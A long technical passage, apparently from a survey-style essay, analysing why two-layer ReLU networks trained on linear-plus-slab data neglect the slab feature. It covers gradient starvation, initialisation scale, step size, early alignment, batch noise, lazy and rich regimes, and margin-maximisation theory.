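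At t = 4/η the linear weight exceeds a typical slab weight by a factor of (2/√k)/(0.2η/√(dk)) = 10√d/η, or 1,000 in the example. For the unit with the largest slab weight out of 100, the factor is nearer 400, so the ratio is still of order √d, up to logarithmic factors. The slab weights also differ in sign from unit to unit, so their contributions to the output partly cancel. Switching x₂ from 1 to −1 on a positive example typically changes the output, which is about 1, by only about 0.0003.

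### Three causes of neglect

The calculation contains three separate reasons why the slab weight stays small: cancellation, sorting and saturation.

The slab coordinate averages zero within each class, so its contributions to the gradient can cancel. If w₂ is exactly zero, the gate opens equally often for slab values 1 and −1, and the population gradient for w₂ is zero. The slab weight can therefore grow only if it is already nonzero, and the push on it is proportional to b. The push on the linear weight is ηv/2 even when w₁ is zero, so that weight can grow from zero.

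Sorting then removes the push proportional to b. That push exists only because noise sometimes leaves a gate so close to its threshold that the slab value determines whether it is on. This practically never happens once the linear weight is much larger than the noise weights. In the theorem, sorting takes one step because the step size is large and the initial weights are small. Under gradient flow, the units change direction more gradually, in a phase called early alignment.

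Growth stops once the hinge loss reaches zero on every example. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) worked out a simple case for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network. With suitable starting weights and identical examples within each class, the output under the hinge loss grows exponentially until it reaches 1 and then stays there.

They also coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which one feature reduces the loss so far that little gradient is left for another. In their model, trained with the logistic loss, every positive example contains one feature and a fraction λ also contain a second, while negative examples contain neither. Suppose λ is 0.1 and training stops once the network gives every positive example at least a 99.99% probability of being positive. It then gives an example with only the second feature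 at most a 72% probability, even though that feature occurs only in positive examples.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened the dog pictures and darkened the cat pictures in a standard data set. A deep network trained on the altered pictures classified altered test pictures perfectly but scored 43.2% on the originals. They attribute this to the frequency of the brightness cue. But brightness is a simple cue too, so the experiment cannot show whether its frequency or its simplicity explains the result.

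*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses networks in a linear regime under the cross-entropy loss and finds that starvation arises when features differ widely in strength and the network couples their learning.

On LSN data, saturation matters less than this history might suggest. In the model of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, the second feature receives a weaker but steady push, so it grows less if training stops early. The slab weight, however, receives almost no push after the first step, well before the loss reaches zero. In Shah and colleagues' proof, saturation mainly limits the number of steps over which errors can compound.

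A result by Vasudeva and colleagues supports this reading. They use the loss −y f(x), which never saturates, and gradient flow on their two-dimensional Gaussian clusters still turns every unit towards the linear coordinate, provided the separation and spread of the clusters meet certain conditions.

The same causes appear in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, where a linear shortcut competes with a pattern in two other coordinates. Let w be the current value of the shortcut weight and θ the initial length of a unit's weight vector. Early in training, once the shortcut weight's sign matches the output weight's, it gains about η(|w| + θ) per step. The weights on the two-coordinate pattern gain at most about η times their current length, plus a term smaller than ηθ by a factor of √d, up to logarithms. Both can compound at a similar rate, but the shortcut has what they call a much larger "head start".

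Like the push on the slab weight, the push on the two-coordinate pattern is small because it is proportional to the probability that the noise and the shortcut together leave w · x close enough to zero for the pattern to determine whether the ReLU is active. LaBonte and Muthukumar use a step size that shrinks as d grows, so the shortcut needs about log log d/η steps to dominate, rather than one. Under their logistic loss, the push on the pattern then falls exponentially as y f(x) grows on the examples where the shortcut is right. They train both layers, which suggests that the mechanism does not depend on fixing the output weights.

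### A slab with a nonzero average

We can test the role of cancellation by making the slab coordinate slightly lopsided. Suppose its value on positive examples is 1 with probability (1 + q)/2 and −1 with probability (1 − q)/2, so that it averages q in the positive class. The population gradient for w₂ becomes

−(v/4)[(1 + q)Φ(a + b) − (1 − q)Φ(a − b)].

At the start both values of Φ are about ½, so the first step moves the slab weight by ηvq/4 in addition to the earlier 0.2ηvb. The new term doesn't depend on b, so it doesn't shrink as d grows. The two terms are equal when q is about 0.8/√d. At d = 10,000 this is 0.008, so 50.4% of the positive examples have slab value 1 and 49.6% have −1.

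Sorting no longer stops the slab weight from growing either. In a unit with positive v, the gate is now open on all positive examples, and the slab weight gains ηvq/2 at every further step. With q = 0.2 in the example above, a split of 60% to 40%, these units have a linear weight of 0.15 and a slab weight of about 0.025 after three steps. That slab weight is more than a hundred times the typical value with a symmetric slab. The output on positive examples is about 0.875 or 0.625, depending on the slab value.

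A small linear correlation with the label is enough to give the slab coordinate, x₂, a visible effect on the network's output. The network would still classify every example correctly with x₂ randomised, because the linear weight remains six times as large as the slab weight.

### LSN data without noise coordinates

If we keep the slab symmetric but remove the noise coordinates, d = 2 and Z disappears. Which examples a gate is open on then depends only on the signs of w₁ + w₂, w₁ − w₂ and −w₁, so each Φ in the formulas becomes either 0 or 1.

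In half of the units, |w₂| starts larger than |w₁|. Their gates are open for one slab value and closed for the other, so nothing cancels, and the first step changes the slab weight by ηv/4 in absolute value. With d = 10,000, the typical change was 0.002ηv, 125 times smaller. Cancellation within a class therefore requires both a symmetric slab and the noise coordinates. The noise makes the state of the gate almost independent of the slab value, so an average over open gates includes both slab values about equally.

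Assume that the initial weights are much smaller than a single step. In most units the first step still sorts the gates by class, and the slab weight then stops changing. The exceptions are the quarter of units with positive v that start with |w₂| > w₁ > 0. If w₂ is positive, such a unit is open only on the example (1, 1), and each step adds ηv/4 to both of its weights. The difference w₁ − w₂ never changes, so the gate stays closed on (1, −1) and the unit keeps growing in the direction (1, 1). If w₂ is negative, the unit grows in the direction (1, −1) instead.

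These units have slab weights as large as their linear weights, but the network as a whole still neglects the slab coordinate. A wide network has about as many units on one diagonal as on the other, and

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ whenever |x₂| ≤ x₁.

On positive LSN examples, |x₂| equals x₁, so the slab coordinate drops out of the sum. If we randomise x₂ on a negative example, both terms are zero. With a small step size, the decision boundary is a very shallow V, x₁ = −|x₂|/17, instead of the straight line x₁ = 0 that the theorem's network would have. The theorem's claim about individual weights therefore needs the noise coordinates, but even without them the network's output would barely depend on the slab.

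The diagonal units also survive because LSN values are exact points. When a unit grows along (1, 1), the example (1, −1) lies almost exactly on the threshold of its gate. If the values were spread out, about half of the examples around (1, −1) would open the gate and push w₁ up and w₂ down, turning the unit towards the linear coordinate. The Gaussian clusters of Vasudeva and colleagues are spread out in this way, which helps to explain why, without any noise coordinates, every unit in their two-dimensional result ends up pointing along x₁.

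## How do initialisation scale and step size decide the outcome?

Multiplying w by a positive number never changes the sign of w · x, so a unit's gate depends on the direction of w, not its length. As long as y f(x) is below 1 on every example, the hinge gradient depends on the input weights only through the gates, so a short and a long weight vector that point the same way receive the same update. The short vector loses its random starting direction and ends up pointing almost entirely in the direction of the update, while the long one hardly turns.

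### Step size relative to the initial weights

An exact rule follows. Keep the output weights fixed, as Shah and colleagues do, and multiply the initial input weights and the step size by the same number. All later input weights then grow by that number too, and every gate has the same history, up to the first step at which some y f(x) reaches 1. Until then, only the ratio of step size to initial weight matters. On LSN data, a convenient form of this ratio is

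δ = (η|v|/2) / ‖w̄‖,

which is the distance the linear weight moves in one step divided by the initial length of the noise weights. The theorem's initialisation makes δ equal to (η/2) log² d, or about 42 in the running example (d = 10,000, k = 100, η = 1).

The hinge loss stops the linear weight at about 2/√k whatever the step size, so ‖w̄‖ must also be well below 2/√k (0.2 in the example) for the gates to sort by class. The table ignores sampling error. A gate is in the wrong state if it is open on an example when the label and v have opposite signs, or closed when they have the same sign.

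| Initial length of noise weights | δ at η = 1 | Wrong gates after one step | Wrong gates when the linear weight reaches 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 (the theorem) | 42 | almost none | almost none |
| 0.05 | 1 | 16% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 48% | 42% |

In the middle row, four steps are enough to sort the gates, but one is not. The last row corresponds to input weights with variance 1/d, a common choice in practice, and its gates are still close to random at the end. The figures in that row are rough because the outputs start at a typical size of 0.7 instead of near zero. A smaller step size lowers δ and lengthens training but does not change the last column.

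### Does neglect need a large step?

For unlimited data, the population gradients from the previous section show what happens without the lower limit on η in Shah and colleagues' theorem. In a unit with positive v, each step raises the ratio a = w₁/‖w̄‖ by δ and multiplies the slab weight by about 1 + δφ(a). In a unit with negative v, each step lowers a by δ and the factor is about 1 − δφ(a). As δ goes to zero, the product of these factors approaches e^(1/2) for positive v and e^(−1/2) for negative v, because the area under half of the normal curve is ½.

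| δ | Total change in slab weight, v positive | Total change in slab weight, v negative |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 (gradient flow) | × 1.65 | × 0.61 |
| 1 | × 1.84 | × 0.43 |
| 5 | × 3.0 | × −1.0 |
| 42 | × 18 | × −16 |

Large steps thus make the slab weight grow more. With small steps, the push on a unit's slab weight fades as its gates sort, whereas a large step applies the initial push over the whole distance. For a given initialisation, smaller steps strengthen the neglect on LSN data, so the theorem's lower limit on η reflects the method of proof, not the network's behaviour. The gradient-flow factors also hold when the output weights are trained, because v multiplies the speed of both weights and cancels from their ratio.

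### Early alignment

In the theorem, the input weights start tiny and the output weights are fixed at an ordinary size. Most other theory trains both layers and starts both small. Training under gradient flow then has two phases. In the first, called early alignment, the units turn towards a few directions while they are still too small to affect the output. In the second, they grow.

To see why the phases separate, let D(w) be the average of y x over the training set, counting examples with a closed gate as zero. While all outputs are near zero, the hinge loss gives

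dw/dt = v D(w) and dv/dt = w · D(w).

The logistic loss gives the same equations with a factor of ½. Neither equation contains any other unit, so each unit evolves on its own. The equations also change v² and ‖w‖² at the same rate, which keeps v² − ‖w‖² constant. Suppose that this difference is zero and v is positive, and write u for the direction w/‖w‖. Then

du/dt = D − (u · D)u and d(log ‖w‖)/dt = u · D.

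The length of w does not appear in the equation for u, so the time a unit takes to turn does not depend on the initialisation scale. Growth is exponential, so a unit of initial length λ takes time of about log(1/λ)/‖D‖ to reach ordinary size. If λ is small enough, the unit therefore has plenty of time to turn before it reaches that size.

The direction the unit turns towards comes from a single function of the data,

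G(u) = u · D(u), which is the average of y ReLU(u · x).

G measures how well the unit's activity agrees with the labels. As long as no gate changes, D is constant, and D − (u · D)u is the gradient of G on the sphere of unit vectors. Units with positive output weights move to increase G, and those with negative output weights move to decrease it. Both stop turning where D(u) is parallel to u, at directions called extremal vectors. While a unit is increasing G and its gates stay fixed, g = u · D obeys dg/dt = ‖D‖² − g², so it approaches its limit ‖D‖ exponentially fast.

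For unlimited LSN data one can write G down. Let ρ be the length of the noise part of u, and let H(m) be the average of ReLU(m + ρZ) for a standard normal Z. Then

G(u) = u₁/2 + ¼[H(u₁ + u₂) + H(u₁ − u₂) − 2H(u₁)].

The first term rises steadily with u₁. The bracket measures the curvature of H. For small u₂ it is about u₂² φ(u₁/ρ)/ρ, so its slope is zero at u₂ = 0. G is ½ in the direction of the linear coordinate and ¼ in that of the slab coordinate. A positive unit near the slab direction does not stay there, because noise activates it on half of the negative examples, which push it towards the linear coordinate.

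G also explains the diagonal units that appeared once the noise coordinates were removed. Without noise, G is about 0.35 along (1, 1), and its slope falls to zero as a unit approaches that direction from the slab side. The unit therefore stops at the diagonal, even though G rises again just beyond it.

### How small do the initial weights have to be?

The function G and its extremal vectors come from *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018). The paper considers full-batch gradient descent in the limit where both the initial weights and the step size go to zero. Maennel and colleagues argued that a network of any width then ends at one of finitely many functions, which depend only on the training data. Units near an extremal vector with a larger ‖D‖ grow faster and so affect the output first.

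In their experiments, they trained a network with 200 hidden units to fit five points on a zigzag. With the initial weights scaled by 0.1 or less, the network joined the points with straight lines. As they raised the scale from 0.2 to 0.8, the learned function curved more between the points.

A result about a limit does not show what happens at any particular initial scale. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024) pointed out in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* that Maennel and colleagues did not bound the time alignment takes. Alignment has to finish within a time of order log(1/λ), before the outputs become large, and the argument Maennel and colleagues gave does not show that it does.

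Min and colleagues proved such a bound for data in which examples with the same label have positive inner products and examples with different labels have negative ones. Let μ > 0 be the smallest cosine between yx and y′x′ over all pairs of examples. If the loss is logistic or exponential, each unit starts with |v| = ‖w‖, and the initial weights are small enough, then alignment on n examples takes time of order (log n)/√μ. By then, each positive unit is either open on exactly the positive examples or closed on all examples, and each negative unit is either open on exactly the negative examples or closed on all examples. The loss later falls like 1/t, and the first-layer weight matrix approaches a matrix whose stable rank (the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares) is at most 2.

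The theorem requires an extremely small initial scale, of order exp(−(n/√μ) log n)/√k. For 100 examples, the exponential factor is e^−460 even when μ takes its best possible value of 1. LSN data also do not meet the assumption on inner products. The noise coordinates contribute a random amount of typical size √d to each inner product, while the informative ones contribute at most 2, so about half of all pairs have the wrong sign. Without the noise, the examples (1, 1) and (1, −1) have inner product zero, which narrowly violates the assumption. If the slab values in this noiseless case were ±½ instead of ±1, μ would be 0.6 and the theorem would apply.

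Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, dropped the assumption on inner products. They treat ReLU and leaky ReLU networks with the square or logistic loss, on almost any data drawn from a continuous distribution, provided that G has no saddle points. Each output weight must start at least as large as the length of its unit's input weights. For an initial scale λ below some threshold, nearly every unit has either aligned with an extremal vector or switched off after a time

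τ = ε log(1/λ)/D_max,

where D_max is the largest value of ‖D‖ and ε is any constant below ⅓. The outputs are still of order λ^(2−4ε) at that point. The threshold for λ depends on the data but not on the number of hidden units, so the result survives in infinitely wide networks. The exceptions are units that start out pointing almost exactly the wrong way, which can take arbitrarily long to turn.

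How the threshold depends on the dimension and the sample size is unknown in general. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, works it out for the case where the labels follow a linear rule β and the inputs x and −x are equally likely. If Σ is the average of x xᵀ, then D(w) equals Σβ/2 for every w, so the gates make no difference and the only extremal vectors are Σβ and its opposite. Every unit aligns with one of them if λ is at most of order 1/d and the sample size is at least of order d³ log d. A threshold of 1/d is far less restrictive than e^−460, but the required sample size is around 10¹³ at d = 10,000.

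Boursier and Flammarion also found a case in which early alignment permanently prevents the network from fitting its training data. The network is trained with the square loss on three points, roughly (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Two hidden units are enough to fit these points with a V. But from small initial weights, all the active units with positive output weights align with one extremal vector. Their gates are open on all three points, so together they act as a single linear function. Adding a unit with a negative output weight would only raise the loss, so the network ends at the best straight line, whatever its width.

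A network also needs to learn a V-shaped function to use the slab coordinate. On LSN data, it can ignore the V without losing accuracy. In Boursier and Flammarion's example, the network fails to learn the V even though no simpler function fits the data. Such failures are evidently not typical, since Shah and colleagues' networks learned the complex coordinates once the simple one was no longer available.

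Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, describe a similar dependence on the initial scale in a simpler model, linear regression in which each weight is a product of several trained factors. When many weight vectors fit the data, gradient flow from small initial values ends close to the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to have few nonzero weights.

### Weights that barely move

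At the opposite extreme, the units barely turn. If the input weights have variance 1/d, each weight vector has length about 1. With the output weights kept at ±1/√k, training moves each linear weight by about 2/√k, so each unit turns less in a wider network. When the network is very wide, the gates stay practically fixed and the output becomes a linear function of the changes in the weights. This is the lazy regime, as opposed to the rich regime, in which units change direction.

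With d = 10,000 and a million hidden units, each linear weight moves by 0.002, while the initial weights are typically around 0.01. Nobody could tell from a single unit which coordinate the network uses. However, every linear weight moves in the direction of its own output weight, and the output adds up a million such changes. If the gates stay fixed on LSN data, then after 4/η steps training has added approximately

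x₁ + 0.3 x₂²/d

to the initial output. The slab term is about 0.00003. A network with fixed gates can respond to the slab only through the slight influence that x₂ has on which gates are open, and one coordinate among 10,000 has very little. So the network neglects the slab here too, but its weights don't show it.

In the limit of infinite width, a lazy network is a kernel method, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Morwani and colleagues use the similarity

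K(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ κ(cos θ), with κ(u) = (1/π)[2u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)],

where θ is the angle between x and x′. For nearly perpendicular inputs, κ(u) is about 0.32 + u + 0.48u². The linear term can pick up the linear coordinate, while slab coordinates, which average zero in both classes, have to rely on the smaller square term.

Their Theorem 4.2 concerns data with one linear coordinate, x₁ = γy, and d − 1 three-point slab coordinates like the one in LSN data, in every combination of signs. It describes the kernel classifier with the largest margin, which is the function f with the smallest norm (in the kernel's own function space) for which y f(x) ≥ 1 on every example. If an input combines x₁ from one example with all the other coordinates from another, the classifier predicts the label of the example that supplied x₁. This holds for every sufficiently small ε, whenever 7 ≤ γ < ε√d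 and d is larger than some number N that depends on ε.

Because the data are symmetric, all 2^(d−1) positive examples must have the same weight in the sum, so the proof only has to solve for two weights, one for the positives and one for the single negative. This gives the classifier explicitly, and a linear approximation in x₁ then determines the sign of its output. A sharper version states that the prediction is positive whenever x₁ ≥ 0.73 and negative whenever x₁ ≤ −0.95γ, even if the other coordinates belong to the opposite class. Changing x₁ alone by an amount of order γ therefore flips the prediction. A classifier that used all the slab coordinates could withstand much larger changes, of order √d.

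This result is weaker than the one for LSN data in two ways. It concerns only predicted labels, so a network like C, whose outputs shrink when the slab coordinate is randomised, would satisfy it. It also requires the linear coordinate to be at least seven times as large as each slab coordinate, whereas the two have equal size in LSN data. The extra size is probably necessary because the square terms of the d − 1 slab coordinates add up. Morwani and colleagues' Theorem 4.1, the counterpart for the rich regime, needs only γ ≥ 1 and covers a much wider class of data.

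Their experiments compared the two regimes using image features from a pretrained network. They tracked the effective rank of the first-layer weights, roughly the number of directions that matter in the weight matrix. It fell sharply towards the end of training in the rich regime but stayed high throughout in the lazy regime. The lazy networks still depended mostly on a few directions of the input. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, a lazy network was 80% accurate on intact data and 68% accurate when 15 of the 2,048 directions came from the right image and the rest from another one. A rich network needed only 10 directions from the right image to keep 76% accuracy. Swapping the remaining directions changed the outputs by 56% in the lazy network and 34% in the rich one, so the lazy network ignored those directions less completely.

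Networks in the lazy regime did not always neglect features less than those in the rich regime. When the inputs were digits stacked on photographs, the lazy network kept 99.5% accuracy on such mixtures using two directions, while the rich network kept 94% using a single direction.

### Noise from small batches

The effects of step size and batch noise are easy to confuse because large steps amplify the noise. In the running example, the theorem's batches are so large that the sampling error on the slab weight is about 1/3,500 of the linear weight's gain per step. The theorem therefore establishes neglect when there is almost no noise, and it does not cover small batches.

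One can estimate their effect on LSN data by extending the earlier calculation of the sampling error in the noise weights. Over T fresh batches of n examples, the errors partly cancel and their sum grows like √T, while the linear weight grows like T. If the initial weights are negligible, the ratio of the linear weight to the noise weights becomes

a = √(nT/2d).

The step size cancels out, and batch size matters only through nT, the number of examples seen so far. If training reuses the same N examples, each pass repeats the same sampling error, and a levels off at about √(N/2d).

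At a ratio of 5, fewer than one gate in a million is in the wrong state, and reaching that ratio takes about 50d examples. Since the hinge loss ends training after about 4/η steps, a batch size of n provides enough examples only if η is below about 0.08n/d, which is about 0.00026 for n = 32 and d = 10,000. With larger steps, batch noise can work against the mechanism behind the theorem by keeping the gates unsorted until some examples drop out of the gradient, after which the formulas no longer apply.

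The noise from training on one randomly chosen example at a time can also favour simple networks. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) proves that when infinitely wide networks are trained this way on regression, their input weights and biases collapse onto at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups. Units that share a direction act as one, so the infinitely wide network is then equivalent to a finite one. Unlike the alignment theorems, this result needs neither small initial weights nor special data.

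The noise responsible for the collapse comes from Gaussian noise that Liang and colleagues add to every weight at every step, not from the batches. They also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. They then let the step size go to zero, which averages out the randomness from picking examples and leaves only the added noise. Finally, they let the added noise go to zero as well.

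The bound can also be very loose. When the number of inputs n is at most d + 1 and the inputs are in general position, a hyperplane can divide them in every possible way, so P is at least 2^(n−1). For 100 such inputs, that is more than 10²⁹. A small number of directions also does not determine which features a network uses, since network B has only four directions and classifies by the slab coordinate.

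Batch noise cannot remove every irrelevant weight either. Each update to w is a combination of training inputs, so any part of the initial w perpendicular to all of them stays unchanged, whatever the batch size. Weight decay does remove this part, which exists whenever there are fewer examples than dimensions.

### How training forgets its starting point

Under gradient flow, v² − ‖w‖² never changes, so every unit carries a permanent trace of its initial weights. Finite steps break this conservation law. If g is the average of y x over the examples in a batch that open the gate, and the loss has not yet saturated, one step changes v² − ‖w‖² by exactly

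η²[(w · g)² − v²‖g‖²].

Even full-batch steps cause some drift, but sampling error adds more at each step, in proportion to η²/n, where η is the step size and n is the batch size. Over a whole run, the drift from sampling error therefore grows with the sum of η² over all steps, divided by n.

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* uses this same quantity as its measure of time when tracking how fast stochastic gradient descent loses its dependence on the initial scale. The experiments trained ResNets, a type of deep image classifier, from initial scales between 0.1 and 2.5, and recorded the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy. With step size 0.001 and batches of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although training accuracy exceeded 99.5% throughout. Extending training to 5,000 passes over the data barely changed the gap, but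 larger steps reduced it.

| Initial step size | Gap, batches of 16 | Gap, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| 0.01 | 9.7 points | 23.8 points |
| 0.1 | 4.5 points | 8.1 points |

For a fixed number of passes, the number of steps is inversely proportional to the batch size n, so the clock is proportional to η²/n². Networks trained with batches of 128 and step size 0.1 should then forget roughly as much as those trained with batches of 16 and step size 0.01, and the gaps are indeed close, at 8.1 and 9.7 points. Dividing both step sizes by ten gives 23.8 and 22.8 points. Adding weight decay at step size 0.01 reduced the gap to 0.3 points for both batch sizes, so weight decay was far more effective than noise at that step size.

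These are deep networks with normalisation layers, and the experiments measured test accuracy, not which features the networks used. The results support the idea that large steps and small batches erase the effect of the initial scale, but they don't show whether a network that no longer depends on its starting point also uses more of the available features. On LSN data, even gradient flow, which retains the effect of its initialisation, leaves the slab coordinate unused.

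## Would longer training bring the ignored feature back?

Longer training would not bring the ignored feature back with the hinge loss, because training stops once the loss is zero. With the logistic loss the weights keep changing, because once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights lowers the loss further. As *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains for linear models, the loss can then approach zero, but no finite weights reach it. The weights grow without limit, and only their direction can settle. The network eventually uses the slab coordinate if the slab weights grow faster than the linear ones, and ignores it more completely over time if they grow more slowly.

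For linear classifiers, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weight vector towards the hard-margin support vector machine, the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Late in training, an example's gradient carries a factor of about exp(−y f(x)). An example with y f(x) = 20 therefore contributes about 1/22,000 as much to the gradient as one with y f(x) = 10, and the weight vector becomes a sum of the examples nearest the boundary. Convergence is extremely slow because the error in the direction shrinks only logarithmically as the loss falls.

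### Where the direction settles

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied homogeneous networks, whose output scales with a fixed power of the weights (the square, for a bias-free network with one hidden layer). Their theorem applies from the moment the average logistic loss drops below (log 2)/n on n examples, which guarantees that every prediction is right. The argument is simplest for the exponential loss. Let 𝓛 be the sum of exp(−y f(x)) over the training set, and define a smoothed margin

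γ̃ = log(1/𝓛) / ‖θ‖².

This differs from the parameter-norm margin by at most (log n)/‖θ‖², which vanishes as the weights grow. Lyu and Li split the motion of θ into growth along its own direction and turning. With θ̂ = θ/‖θ‖, they show that under gradient flow

d log γ̃ / d log ‖θ‖ ≥ 2 ‖dθ̂ / d log ‖θ‖‖².

The smoothed margin rises whenever θ changes direction. Since the margin has an upper limit, these changes must become negligible relative to the growth in θ's norm, so the gradient eventually becomes parallel to θ.

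A direction with this property is a KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker): it meets the first-order conditions for the largest parameter-norm margin. Scale θ so that the smallest y f(x) is 1. The conditions then say that there are numbers λ_i ≥ 0, nonzero only for examples with y_i f(x_i) = 1, such that every hidden unit satisfies

w_j = v_j Σ λ_i y_i x_i and v_j = w_j · Σ λ_i y_i x_i,

where both sums run over the examples that open the unit's gate. The extremal vectors of early alignment obey the same rule with equal weights on all examples. Late in training, only the examples with the lowest scores count.

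Lyu and Li left open whether the direction could circle forever among several KKT points, and they built a smooth function on which gradient flow does circle. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that this cannot happen in ReLU networks, because the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. Their proof assumes that the loss is already low enough and that the network has no biases, but it sets no other condition on the width or the initial weights. For ReLU networks, both results apply to gradient flow, not to gradient descent with finite steps.

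A KKT point need not have the largest margin. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same point and adds that at any finite time the direction satisfies the KKT conditions only approximately. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) obtains global optimality for networks with a single input and a skip connection (a direct link from input to output), but LSN data have many inputs. The general theorem narrows down the possible endpoints but does not determine which one training reaches.

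We can also infer little from it about training runs of realistic length. For a network with two layers of weights, ‖θ‖ grows like √(log t) under Lyu and Li's rates, so going from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 lengthens θ by only about 40%. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 10,000 passes over the data. With a constant step size, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012, by which time the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Ordinary training stops long before the limit, but the network may still change visibly before training stops. Ji and Telgarsky plot a network with 10,000 hidden units whose scores on two-dimensional data kept changing well after it first classified every example correctly.

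### Which networks can be endpoints

A small example shows how much the KKT conditions determine. Let the positive examples be (γ, 1) and (γ, −1) and the negative example be (−γ, 0), with no noise coordinates. Here γ is the size of the linear coordinate relative to the slab, and γ = 1 gives the LSN values. The calculations below apply the theorem to this example and do not come from the papers.

The network that ignores the slab, with positive units along (1, 0) and negative units along (−1, 0), is a KKT point for every γ. If the two positive examples have equal λ, their slab parts cancel and the sum points along the linear coordinate, as the conditions require. With noise coordinates, it is enough to find positive λ that make the slab and noise parts of the examples in each class sum to zero. Such λ almost certainly exist once each class has well over 2d examples.

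Networks B and C, by contrast, are not KKT points. Both contain units that point along the slab coordinate alone. The only example that can push such a unit along x₂ is (1, 1) or (1, −1), and it also pushes the unit along x₁. Although B and C have zero hinge loss, logistic training would gradually change them.

If γ is above 1, the neglecting network is the only possible endpoint. The two positive examples then have a positive inner product with each other, and both have a negative inner product with the negative example. A positive unit's weights must be a sum of examples that open its gate, so a unit that is open on one positive example is open on the other too. All positive units therefore share one direction. If that direction leaned towards (γ, 1), the score there would be higher than at (γ, −1), so only (γ, −1) could have a nonzero λ, and the units would have to lean towards (γ, −1)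 instead. By symmetry, they can't lean towards (γ, −1) either, so the direction must be (1, 0). Long training therefore removes the slab coordinate from the network for any width and initial weights, provided the loss gets low enough for the theorem to apply.

For γ below 1, there are other endpoints. A unit along (γ, 1) is inactive on (γ, −1), and a unit along (γ, −1) is inactive on (γ, 1), so a network can handle each positive cluster with separate units. This network is also a KKT point, and it does use the slab, because its units respond fully only when x₂ has the right sign and size. At exactly γ = 1, units along (1, 1) can survive too, as in the earlier example without noise coordinates.

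### Does a large margin call for both coordinates?

Shah and colleagues motivate their theorem with the expectation that a "large-margin" network should give equal weight to the linear and slab coordinates. On this view, a network that neglects the slab has a smaller margin than it could have. Whether this is right depends on which margin is meant.

We start with the parameter-norm margin and define the size of a unit as |v|‖w‖. For a given size, v² + ‖w‖² is smallest when |v| = ‖w‖, where it equals twice the size. Maximising the parameter-norm margin therefore means getting the largest possible scores from a fixed total size.

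A positive unit of size 1 along the linear coordinate outputs γ on both positive clusters. If the same total size is split between two units aimed at single clusters, each cluster gets √(1 + γ²)/2. No other arrangement beats the better of these two. A unit that is open on both clusters has an average output of at most γ across them, a unit open on only one has an average of at most √(1 + γ²)/2, and the lower of the two scores cannot exceed the average. The two options are equal when

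γ = √(1 + γ²)/2, or γ = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58.

The negative example always needs a unit along (−1, 0), which gives γ per unit of size. Splitting the total size so that both classes reach the same score gives the last two columns of the table. Halving those figures gives the parameter-norm margin at ‖θ‖ = 1.

| γ | Positive score per unit of size, linear unit | Same, units aimed at clusters | Lowest score per unit of total size, neglecting network | Best possible |
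|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.250 | 0.264 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.083 |

When the coordinates have equal size, the network that gives x₁ and x₂ equal weight on the positives, ½ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ½ReLU(x₁ − x₂), needs 41% more size there than a single unit along x₁. So in the parameter-norm sense, the expectation is wrong for LSN data, and a large margin requires neglect. The expectation is right only when γ is below 1/√3. Even then, neglect reduces the best parameter-norm margin in this example by at most half, and by about 5% at γ = 0.5.

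Shah and colleagues, however, mean the input margin. In the small example, a network without biases outputs zero at the origin, so the negative example can't be further than γ from the boundary, and the neglecting network already achieves γ for every example. With biases, or with enough noise coordinates to supply a constant, a bent boundary can achieve a larger margin. The best distance is then half the gap between opposite classes, √(γ² + ¼), which is 12% more than γ at γ = 1 and about five times γ at γ = 0.1.

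The loss of input margin grows with the number of slab coordinates because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a classifier that uses all of them can reach a margin of order √d. Suppose there are 49 three-point slabs and γ = 1. The network

2x₁ + |x₂| + … + |x₅₀| − 24.5

has an input margin of about 3.6, against 1 for a network that uses x₁ alone. But written out in hidden units with biases, it scores only about 0.21 per unit of total size, against 0.71 for the best network that uses x₁ alone. Logistic training favours the second number, so a preference for large margins can produce a fragile classifier.

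### The limit for very wide networks

The KKT conditions allow several endpoints below γ = 1. But for networks with infinitely many hidden units, Chizat and Bach (2020) prove a stronger result in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*. If the initial units cover every direction and training converges, gradient flow ends at a function with the globally largest margin for a given variation norm. A function's variation norm is essentially the smallest total size of hidden units that can represent it.

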